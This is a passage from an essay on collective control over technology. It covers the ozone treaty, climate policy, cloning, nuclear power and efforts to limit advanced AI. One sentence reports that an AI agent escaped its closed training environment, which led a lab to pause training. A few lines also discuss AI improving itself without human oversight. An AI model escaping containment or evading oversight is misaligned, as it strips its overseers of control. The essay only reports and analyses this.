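Any country that stayed out of the treaty would still enjoy a healthier ozone layer and could also sell CFCs to everyone else. The negotiators dealt with this by requiring members to stop trading in CFCs with non-members. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that such a rule can reverse a country's calculation. As an invented example, suppose that cutting CFCs costs a country 5 units and that its own cut brings it 1 unit of benefit. It will not cut, whatever the others do. Now suppose that exclusion from trade costs an outsider 8 units multiplied by m, the share of world trade that takes place inside the treaty. The country gains by joining if

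1 + 8m > 5

which is true once m is more than a half. Below that point each country does better to stay out, and above it each does better to join. The hard part is to get enough countries in at the start. The Montreal negotiators provided that the treaty would take effect only after countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so nobody had to go first alone.

Trade limits put less pressure on China and India, which had large home markets and could have made CFCs for hundreds of millions of new refrigerators. Both refused to join without help. In London in 1990, rich countries set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays poorer countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The original treaty now has 198 parties, including every UN member state.

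Governments still bargain hard over the fund. Before the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, a technical panel estimated that the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Governments settled on $695 million, almost half of it left over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, describes the sum as adequate.

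### How governments changed the treaty

If governments had stopped at the 1987 cuts, chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising. The treaty succeeded because its members could tighten it. They can speed up the schedule for a listed chemical by a vote that binds every member, without a new round of ratification. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 1990 members replaced the halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries up to 1996. Later changes covered other chemicals, including the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) that industry had adopted as a less damaging substitute for CFCs.

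The treaty also caused a new problem. Many firms replaced the old gases with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but strongly warm the climate. By 2016 the use of HFCs was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. After seven years of talks, governments added them to the treaty through the Kigali Amendment. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), 175 parties had ratified it by October 2026, and world production and consumption of HFCs fell in 2024 after peaking in 2023. The secretariat expects the agreed cuts to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

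Members have also detected violations. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one of the main CFCs had been rising since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. Air samples from South Korea and Japan pointed to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

### How far the ozone layer has recovered

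Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, by the Ozone Secretariat's count. The chemicals already in the air take decades to disappear, so recovery is slow. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme publish a joint assessment every four years. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* summarizes the 2022 edition, which expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies continue. The full 2026 edition is due at the end of the year, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) from NOAA, the US government's agency for the oceans and atmosphere.

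The size of the hole in any one year is weak evidence because it depends heavily on the weather. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because unusually strong winds kept the cold air in place over a wider area. Paul Newman, who led NASA's ozone research for many years, estimates in NOAA (2026) that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals had stayed at the peak they reached in 2000. That would have added roughly a tenth to a fifth to its average extent.

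The treaty's phase-out exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators expected production to decline and very little to leak. Instead, this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to a *Nature Communications* study described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The leaks amount to about 3.6 per cent of production, compared with an earlier estimate of 0.5 per cent, and could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to 2073. The study probably measures recovery by the amount of chlorine and bromine in the air, since the 2022 assessment expected ozone itself to recover much sooner at those latitudes.

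### The world without the treaty

In 2009 Newman and colleagues tried to estimate what the treaty had prevented, using a computer model in which the atmosphere's chemistry, temperature and winds affect one another. They assumed that governments had never regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and that production had grown by 3 per cent a year, doubling about every 23 years.

In the model, the world had lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. Ozone over the poles was depleted all year instead of only in spring. In the 2050s the lower stratosphere above the tropics became cold enough for the kind of chemistry that destroys ozone over Antarctica, and almost all the ozone there disappeared within about five years. By 2060 the radiation that burns skin had more than doubled in summer at northern middle latitudes. The upper atmosphere cooled a great deal because there was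 less ozone to absorb sunlight and heat it.

Continued CFC emissions would have warmed the Earth's surface. CFCs are strong greenhouse gases, and plants damaged by ultraviolet radiation absorb less carbon dioxide. Paul Young and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the damage to plants would have added 0.5 to 1.0°C of warming by the end of this century. The CFCs' greenhouse effect would have added about 1.7°C more.

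Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) studied a shorter period, so their results depend less on assumptions about future growth. They combined the actual weather of recent years with rising levels of the chemicals. In that scenario, the Antarctic hole would have been 40 per cent larger by 2013, and the cold Arctic spring of 2011 would have produced a deep hole there too.

These studies compare the real world with one in which nobody ever regulates the chemicals. A world without the Montreal Protocol might have been less extreme than that. Several countries had already restricted spray cans, and more would surely have acted once the loss reached 17 per cent and sunburn came faster. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries would have made most of the early cuts voluntarily, because richer countries had their own reasons to reduce CFCs. So the models show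 how much depended on the decision to stop using the chemicals, but the treaty's share of the credit is harder to estimate. It is probably largest for the later cuts and for poorer countries, which had less reason to pay for cuts on their own.

### Whether steering was cheap

Several conditions helped the negotiators:

- **Few producers.** A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont in the United States, made about a quarter.
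- **Substitutes.** Chemists could replace CFCs in most uses within about ten years, and customers hardly noticed the difference.
- **Visible trade.** Governments could count what factories made and what crossed their borders, which is much easier than measuring leaks from millions of refrigerators.
- **Industry support.** American producers accepted international limits in 1986. They feared rules that would bind only American firms, and DuPont expected to sell the substitutes.

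A sceptic can say that steering costs little under such conditions and so shows little about humanity's power to direct its future. The American figures support this. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that by 2075 the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein noted that, by the same estimates, the United States would have gained more than $1 trillion even if it had acted alone. Murphy's argument concerns technologies that groups must use or drop out. CFCs were never one of these, since a country that gave them up could still keep its food cold.

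But the low cost was partly a result of the policy. DuPont had stopped its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it when regulation looked likely again. If governments had waited for cheap alternatives to appear, companies would have had little reason to develop them. In 1987, governments could not have been sure of the cost, since some substitutes were still in laboratories.

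Explaining why the steering was easy also means accepting that it happened, which weakens the objection that nobody steers. One can still argue that the conditions that made it easy are rare. The eradication of smallpox, which the World Health Organization certified in 1980, shared some of them. Every country gained, the vaccine was cheap, and the Soviet Union and the United States both supported the campaign during the Cold War. The International Coffee Agreement also had border inspections, but importing countries were paying to raise the exporters' income, and it collapsed when enough members stopped wanting that. There are hardly any successes of similar size where a few powerful countries would lose more than they gain.

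The repair of the ozone layer was an example of what Assadi calls strong coordination, and it succeeded on a problem where countries had little competitive reason not to cooperate. It is weaker evidence about problems in which a country that holds back falls behind its rivals, such as restraining AI.

### Climate policy since 2015

Climate change is a harder test because it lacks most of these advantages. Fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, nearly every firm and household uses them, and some states depend on selling them. In Paris in December 2015, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5°C. Each country sets its own pledge and renews it every five years. Countries face no penalty for missing their pledges, and the agreement does not limit trade with countries that stay out.

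UNEP's annual Emissions Gap Reports compare these pledges with the goal. When governments signed the agreement, the world was heading for about 4°C of warming, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Policies now in place lead to 2.8°C by 2100, according to the 2026 report, as reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Projected warming has therefore fallen by about 1.2°C in eleven years. Some estimates from around 2015 were closer to 3.5°C, which would make the fall about 0.7°C.

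Either way the world remains 0.8°C above the agreement's upper limit and 1.3°C above its lower one. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that warming would still reach 2.6°C if countries carried out their pledges in full. Staying below 1.5°C throughout is no longer possible. To return to 1.5°C by 2100 after a peak of 1.7 to 1.8°C, countries would have to cut emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but the new pledges amount to 11 to 15 per cent. Emissions are still rising and reached 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025.

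The yearly figures also change for reasons unrelated to effort. In 2025 projected warming under current policies fell from 3.1 to 2.8°C, but according to the *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), 0.1°C of the drop came from a change of method, and the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel another 0.1°C. The withdrawal took effect in January 2026. The projection is unchanged in the 2026 report.

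The Paris Agreement may not explain all of the fall since 2015. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. It also reports that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuels more slowly than forecasters expected ten years ago. Solar panels became cheap partly because of German subsidies and Chinese industrial policy that predate Paris, so governments deserve some of the credit even where the treaty does not. As with CFCs, policy helped to create the substitute. But a cheap substitute has not been enough, because people already own coal plants and cars, and states and firms still profit from fossil fuels.

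The Kigali Amendment suggests that some of the difference comes from the form of the agreement. The Ozone Secretariat argues that limits on production suited HFCs better than the Paris model of controlling emissions, because substitutes already existed for many uses. Governments could in principle copy the trade limits too. The European Union's carbon charge on imports of steel, cement and a few other goods, which began in 2026, is a modest step in that direction.

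### Control over ozone and over the climate

Governments deliberately steered the recovery of the ozone layer. Without a world government, they set a global goal, strengthened the plan when it proved too weak, and are on course to reach the goal. They have also set a goal on climate, but they are missing it, and the fall in projected warming is partial steering at best.

What people want affects both outcomes. If governments and voters had not cared about skin cancer, the ozone layer would be much thinner today. The response to climate change is weaker than people say they want. Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 130,000 people in 125 countries, and 89 per cent wanted their government to do more. Sixty-nine per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their income each month, though people guessed that only 43 per cent of their compatriots would. These answers, like the ideal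 number of children people report in fertility surveys, commit no one to anything. Still, if people underestimate one another this much, some of the failure comes from poor information and could be corrected.

People are well able to correct mistakes on ozone, as the responses to illegal CFCs and to HFCs showed, but doing so depends on measurement. WMO has warned that the world is losing its ability to track the layer's long-term recovery as the monitoring network shrinks, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). At the Kigali meeting in November 2026, governments could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations or on further measures against illegal trade. Correcting mistakes on climate is slower and partly impossible. People would have to remove carbon dioxide from the air to bring temperatures back down, and some losses, such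 as melting ice sheets, may not reverse even then.

Leverage worked differently here than in the other cases. China and India could bargain for the Multilateral Fund because the treaty would have failed without them. Individuals had much less leverage, and voters and shoppers mattered mainly when there were enough of them to worry a government or a company. On climate, the states and firms that supply oil, coal and gas also have leverage, because the rest of the world still needs these fuels.

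## Human cloning, nuclear power and advanced AI

Governments could give up CFCs because other chemicals did the same jobs. Some writers, mostly thinking of AI, argue that people cannot refuse a technology that has no substitute, no matter how many want to. If they are right, the objection that nobody steers applies to decisions companies and governments are making now, not only to the distant past. Human cloning and nuclear power seem to count against this view. Nobody has cloned a human being, as far as anyone knows, and the United States went more than thirty years without starting work on a new nuclear power reactor.

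### The argument that bans only delay

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that physical limits and economic incentives have already largely fixed the course of civilization. It compares humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put up barriers, but the water eventually reaches the valley floor. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all paid work.

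They argue that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could have built a telescope before people learned to grind lenses. Once the earlier inventions exist, somebody soon makes the next one, so societies with similar problems end up with similar technologies. Governments can hold some technologies back, but they fail when a technology gives its adopters a quick and overwhelming advantage, as AI that replaces workers would. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They conclude that companies will build such AI and that a country that refuses it will fall far behind.

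The main evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought that independent multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science and that single discoveries needed explaining. They also estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, first became available around 2020, about two years before OpenAI trained the model.

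This is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had died young, people would have had telephones at about the same time. This is weaker evidence that societies cannot refuse a technology, because Bell and Gray both hoped to sell telephones to the same eager public. Merton could also count only the discoveries that people had made, not the ones that no one pursued.

The essay's examples of failed bans have a similar weakness. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and the United States restricted strong encryption in the 1990s. Each time, people who badly wanted the technology got it despite the restrictions. The governments lacked control, but the outcomes matched what many people wanted.

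Barnett and colleagues think their theory can explain two apparent exceptions, nuclear power and human cloning. Nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams could supply electricity for nearly the same price. They accept that cloning looks like a real counterexample, but argue that it would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation.

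### Human cloning

To clone an animal, a biologist removes the nucleus from an egg cell, replaces it with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal being copied, and prompts the egg to divide. The embryo then grows in a surrogate mother. Ian Wilmut, Keith Campbell and their colleagues in Scotland made Dolly the sheep this way in 1996, and she was the only lamb from 277 eggs. Primates proved harder. In 2018 a team in Shanghai reported two live macaques cloned from fetal cells, after placing 79 embryos in 21 surrogates. When the team used cells from adult monkeys, two infants were born alive but soon died.

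Shoukhrat Mitalipov's laboratory in Oregon made cloned human embryos in 2013 and took stem cells from them, but did not try to start a pregnancy. A determined team could probably produce a cloned baby today if it were willing to cause many miscarriages and perhaps several deaths.

Lawmakers acted soon after Dolly the sheep was cloned. A Council of Europe protocol of 1998 forbids its parties to clone human beings, Britain made it a crime in 2001, and dozens of other countries have similar laws. There is no binding worldwide treaty. France and Germany proposed one at the United Nations in 2001, but the talks failed because the United States and others also wanted to ban the cloning of embryos for research. The General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration in 2005. The United States has no federal law against cloning a person, but some states do, and the Food and Drug Administration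 claims authority over any attempt.

Few people want human cloning. Only about one in ten Americans tell Gallup that it is morally acceptable, and infertile couples can have children at much less risk with fertility treatment or donated eggs and sperm. People do clone animals when it pays. Firms clone pet dogs for about $50,000, and in 2016 the Argentine polo player Adolfo Cambiaso rode six clones of one mare as his team won the final of his country's leading tournament.

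Barnett and colleagues' explanation, that cloning offers no large advantage, is plausible, though perhaps incomplete. A country might gain a large advantage by making many copies of a mathematician as gifted as John von Neumann, but the copies would need more than twenty years to grow up, and nobody knows how many would want to do mathematics. A government that feared its rivals would spend its money on something faster.

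Explaining the absence of human clones by the lack of profit leaves out scientists who would break the rules for fame or out of conviction. In 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, which most scientists in the field had agreed not to attempt. Researchers around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Someone like him might have tried cloning by now if laws and professional disapproval had not deterred them. So the absence of human clones reflects a real choice, but an easy one, because hardly anyone would profit from cloning people. Thirty years is too short to tell whether that choice will last.

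### Why the United States stopped building reactors

American utilities ordered about 250 nuclear reactors and cancelled nearly half of them. They had already cancelled dozens before the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which is often blamed for the cancellations. Until 1973, American electricity use doubled about every ten years, and utilities ordered plants expecting this to continue. Growth slowed sharply after the oil shock, which left them with more plants on order than they needed.

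Costs rose at the same time. A reactor costs a great deal to build and little to run, so the high interest rates of the late 1970s and early 1980s hurt nuclear power more than coal. Regulators also changed safety rules while plants were under construction, especially after the accident, and builders had to redo finished work. In a 2020 study, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed most of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. Safety rules, poor management and low productivity all contributed to those expenses, but researchers still disagree about how much each contributed.

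Public opposition sometimes stopped nuclear plants directly. On Long Island, a utility spent more than $5 billion on the Shoreham plant, but Suffolk County decided that residents could not evacuate safely, and it refused to help plan an evacuation. The plant never sold power commercially. Most cancelled projects, though, ended because utilities no longer expected them to be profitable.

Restarting reactor construction in the United States has been hard. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia began operating in 2023 and 2024, years late and at a cost of about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. Technology companies have recently signed contracts to restart closed reactors to power their data centres, so the American retreat from nuclear power may prove temporary. The US navy never stopped building reactors for its submarines, and no other engine can keep a submarine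 under water for months. This fits the claim that people give up a technology only when they have an adequate substitute.

### France and the countries that voted against nuclear power

France had little oil or gas of its own, and in 1974, after the oil shock, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer's government decided to build reactors on a huge scale. A single state-owned utility ordered a few standard designs from one manufacturer, and the state made sure it could borrow cheaply. Ministers and engineers steered the programme with little debate in parliament. France connected more than fifty reactors to its grid by the end of the century, and they now supply about two-thirds of its electricity. But its newest reactor, at Flamanville, reached the grid in December 2024, twelve years late.

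Other countries rejected nuclear power. Austrians voted by 50.5 per cent in 1978 not to open a reactor that their government had already built at Zwentendorf, and it has never run. Italy closed its plants after a referendum in 1987. Germany shut its last three reactors in April 2023, although they still worked. Germany had substitutes for nuclear power, but Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that its phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution as coal plants ran more.

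Nuclear power declined in the United States mainly because it became less profitable, partly as a result of public regulation. Austria, Italy and Germany chose to give it up, while France chose to rely on it. Barnett and colleagues can accept all of this, because they claim only that humanity as a whole will develop roughly the same technologies. But the same invention has affected French and Austrian households very differently, in large part because of political decisions.

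### Replies from people who think technology can be steered

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, uses the title term for the belief that technology follows a fixed path and that nobody is to blame for speeding it up. He gives examples of inventions that were not made, or not used, even though the ingredients existed. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use carts. Greek craftsmen built a geared device for predicting the movements of the sky in the second century BC, and nobody built anything as complex again for some 1,500 years.

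These cases show that the order of invention is less fixed than the essay suggests. They are weaker evidence against the claim that bans only delay technologies, because Mexico now has carts and cars. Drago expects this answer and replies that a theory which allows any length of delay can never be wrong. He also points out that Barnett and colleagues narrow their claim from technologies in general to those that bring a decisive advantage, and that it is easy to wait until everyone has adopted a technology before calling its advantage decisive. That criticism is fair, though judging the size and speed of the advantage and the available substitutes beforehand would avoid the circularity.

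Drago's best positive example is renewable energy. Governments paid for solar and wind power for decades before either could compete with coal. Those subsidies helped make solar power cheap, so policy contributed to its spread even if, as a defender of Mechanize could say, it spread only once it was cheap. Drago wants similar early investment in AI systems that make workers more productive without replacing them. He thinks this must happen while ordinary people still earn enough to be good customers. It is uncertain whether such systems could keep up with full automation, and he concedes that this kind of steering is difficult.

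Ilija Lichkovski, another critic, argues that a few people and moments shape history far more than the rest. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of five American missiles to be a false alarm and did not report an attack. If he had reported one, nuclear war might have followed. The example is a good reply to the claim that choices make no difference, but it is weak evidence of collective control. If everyone's future depended on one officer's judgement, people in general did not control it. Lichkovski's comparison of printing in China and Europe is more relevant. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but their script needed thousands of characters, so the same invention had much smaller effects there.

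In an online discussion that Jan Kulveit started about the essay, the main reply was that humanity can get better at acting together. People coordinate poorly today, the argument went, but they increasingly understand what they are doing and set goals for it, and a civilization that acted on purpose could choose among technologies. A sceptic answered that such a change might take centuries, while AI leaves decades at most. The disagreement is therefore about how quickly governments and companies can learn to cooperate, and the past few years of AI policy give some evidence on that.

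Delay also matters when the outcome cannot be prevented. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay that mostly accepts that technology shapes societies, compares countries that left the British Empire. All of them were probably going to become independent, but Canada did so slowly and peacefully, while India's partition displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. On this view, people who cannot prevent full automation may still be able to delay it until they have prepared for it.

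### When competition makes a technology hard to refuse

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argued in 2015 that both sides of this dispute can be right, each at its own scale. Sociologists who study one invention closely find people arguing, changing their minds and abandoning designs. They conclude that people shape technology, and that the bicycle, for example, could have looked different. Scholars who study whole centuries find trends that no one seems able to alter. To explain these trends, Dafoe proposes a mechanism he calls military-economic adaptationism.

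The mechanism that Assadi finds in the spread of farming also applies to states and weapons. Groups are free to ignore a new technology until a rival uses it to become richer or stronger, and then they must copy it or lose out. Dafoe said in a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that technology opens the door, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

One example in the interview is Japan, whose rulers limited foreign contact and technology for more than two centuries. They could do so only while no stronger power was close enough to punish them. In 1853 American steam warships entered Tokyo Bay and forced the country to open to trade. Within fifteen years a new government had taken over and begun to copy Western industry and arms.

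Statistical evidence also supports this mechanism. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, examined two centuries of technology adoption and found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread among more rivals. Leaders fear attack or coercion, so they support policies that speed adoption. The finding also means that countries face less pressure to adopt quickly where one state dominates or where rivals trust one another more.

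Small differences in growth rates matter a great deal. Suppose a technology makes an adopting country's economy grow one percentage point a year faster than a rival's. After 25 years, the adopter's economy has grown by about 28 per cent relative to the rival's, which is uncomfortable but bearable. If the difference is ten points, it has grown more than tenfold relative to the rival's, and the rival may not be able to defend itself. The table applies this reasoning to the technologies that Barnett and colleagues discuss.

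| Technology | Advantage to a country that adopts it | Time until it matters | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small or unproven | Decades | Fertility treatment |
| Nuclear power | Moderate | About ten years | Coal, gas, sun and wind |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large against an unarmed rival | A few years | An ally's weapons |
| AI that replaces workers | Possibly very large | Perhaps a few years | AI that assists workers, perhaps less productive |

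Barnett and colleagues call nuclear weapons the true test, because nothing else is as powerful. The record is mixed. No treaty stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from building tens of thousands. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries would have the bomb in the 1970s, and nine have it today. South Africa built six and dismantled them. The world's stock has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. Much of this restraint came from inspections and American promises to defend allies. Many governments that could have built a weapon with a decisive advantage did not.

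### Three years of attempts to restrain AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no laboratory stopped. According to The Decoder, three of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote two months later that it would be almost impossible to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work. In October 2025 the institute organized a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. No government adopted the ban.

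An administration that opposed regulation imposed the first forced halt. In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the security risks of the most advanced models. It called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to these models up to 30 days before release. Just Security, a site on national security law, notes that the order does not create a licensing requirement, and that the president could not lawfully have imposed one without a statute.

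On 12 June, before officials had put the order into effect, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, which had been on sale for only a few days. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organizations that the government had vetted (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

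Critics with different politics reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement an involuntary approval system, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, the legal site Lawfare published *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which also treats the arrangement as licensing in practice. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, describing an "opaque, almost vibes-based system."

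This episode counts against the claim that nobody can stop a powerful technology even briefly. One government department took two leading products off the market at once, regardless of what their maker and customers wanted. But it controlled the models' release, not their development, and the halt lasted less than three weeks. OpenAI launched a stronger model, Astra, about two months after it limited GPT-5.6. Officials also acted on security fears, under rules the public could not read. Stratfor warned that limits of this kind could hand Chinese firms a victory, which is the pressure Dafoe describes.

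### Limits that the laboratories proposed themselves

By the autumn of 2026 some of the people building AI were asking for limits. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that laboratories had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. According to Mink's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, he wanted voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. That month OpenAI also paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment.

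In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose humanity's control over its future.

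Laboratories need a common measure if they are to keep to common limits. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for it as a way to compare developers, and published his company's own figures as a first step. Researchers calculate it from the probability p that a model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next in a text of N words:

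loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

A language model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better one that gives each a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. A perplexity limit would forbid laboratories to go below a set value until they had met the safety conditions. Limiting the computing power used in training would be simpler, but as algorithms improve, the same amount of computing power can produce a better model.

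Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's figures, offered to work on shared measures, and agreed that people must avoid a situation in which AI improves itself without human oversight. But he sees three drawbacks in using the measure as a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable, laboratories could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Perplexity describes a model before that stage, so a laboratory that had reached the limit could keep making its model more capable without changing its score.

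Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. The coffee treaty had stamped certificates and customs officers, and the ozone treaty had trade limits. So far the laboratories have a candidate measure, but they dispute its usefulness. A laboratory that quietly ignored a limit would gain on those that respected it, which is why OpenAI's leaders say they want shared rules.

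Even so, the change since 2023 is considerable. Altman and Brockman once thought that stopping the technology was almost impossible and now say they would accept never building it. Such statements are easy to make, and a company that asks for limits on everybody may be protecting its own position. The pause and the published figures are better evidence of change. OpenAI says the pause hurt it competitively, and Pachocki acknowledges that the figures help competitors see where his company stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts that OpenAI gave something up by disclosing them and calls the measure a good candidate. These are small steps towards the cooperation that Kulveit's side of the argument expects to grow, and nobody can yet tell whether it will grow fast enough.

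### What people say they want from AI

Polls in the United States show wide support for caution. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was shown to be safe, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent wanted fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for such limits, but Gallup found similar support that year, with 80 per cent of respondents wanting the government to keep rules for AI safety even if they slowed development.

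Judging by the polls, AI policy has followed public opinion poorly. Laboratories trained stronger models each year, and Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* reports that the Trump administration repealed requirements its predecessor had introduced.

The polls may overstate how firmly people hold these views. Most respondents had probably thought little about superintelligence, and many use AI at work or at home. Gallup also found that most Americans thought it important for their country to have more advanced AI than others. Someone can want all countries to slow down without wanting their own to slow down alone. A government can satisfy both wishes only through an agreement with its rivals, so part of the gap between opinion and policy comes from the lack of one rather than from contempt for voters.

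### How much control people have over new technologies

The French government and Austrian and Italian voters deliberately steered their countries' electricity supplies. Governments also set out to prevent human cloning and have succeeded so far. Nobody steers the development of AI as a whole. A handful of companies and officials in Washington and Beijing make deliberate decisions that affect it, but each is responding to the others, and some of them proposed shared goals only a few weeks ago.

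People's wishes have affected these three technologies to very different degrees. If most people had wanted clones of themselves, somebody would probably have made them by now. Countries where the public feared nuclear power more tended to build less of it, though in the United States costs mattered at least as much. AI development depends strongly on what people will pay for and weakly on what they tell pollsters about how fast it should go. Each person can choose how much AI to use but hardly affects the total.

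The ability to correct a decision depends on what remains afterwards. Germany cannot easily reopen the reactors it is dismantling, and American firms had to relearn how to build reactors. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did within days, but nobody can recall a model once its files are on the internet. Engineers also still know how to train a model after it is withdrawn.

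People had the most leverage where a technology needed many of them to cooperate. A cloning project would need women to donate eggs and carry pregnancies, most of which would fail, and the Shoreham plant could not open without a county's help. AI laboratories depend on customers, chip makers and a small number of skilled researchers. Drago thinks such researchers, one of whom Meta reportedly offered a billion dollars, could shift the direction of the field by choosing what to work on. Other workers have less leverage, because a laboratory does not need the consent of the people whose jobs its systems would do.

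## Oil-funded states

Some governments hardly need their citizens' work or taxes because oil pays for most of what they do. These states are the nearest existing test of whether people who have never controlled their country can still have leverage over its rulers, and can lose it. That claim is the best reply to the objection that nobody controls humanity's future.

Suppose a ruler collects 100 units of revenue a year, 90 of them from taxes on his subjects' work. The subjects threaten a strike that would halve those taxes unless he builds them a hospital for 20 units. He builds it, because the strike would cost him 45. Then prospectors find oil, which soon supplies 90 of his 100 units. The same strike would now cost him 5, so he would refuse the same demand. If control means setting goals for the whole country and achieving them, the subjects never had it, but they have lost the power to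 make him build a hospital.

Around 1910 Kuwait's ruler, Sheikh Mubarak, raised taxes on the pearl trade, and several leading merchants sailed for Bahrain with their boats and crews. Mubarak needed their money, so he cancelled the new taxes and asked them to come back. The merchants could make the ruler change his mind even though they did not govern Kuwait. The political scientist Jill Crystal found that oil later made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to merchants.

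### How oil replaces consent

Scholars use the term "rentier state" for a government that relies largely on income from abroad, which few of its people help to produce. Oil is a good source of such income. Saudi Arabia's state oil company employs about 75,000 people in a country of about 35 million, and in 2024 oil supplied roughly three-fifths of the government's revenue.

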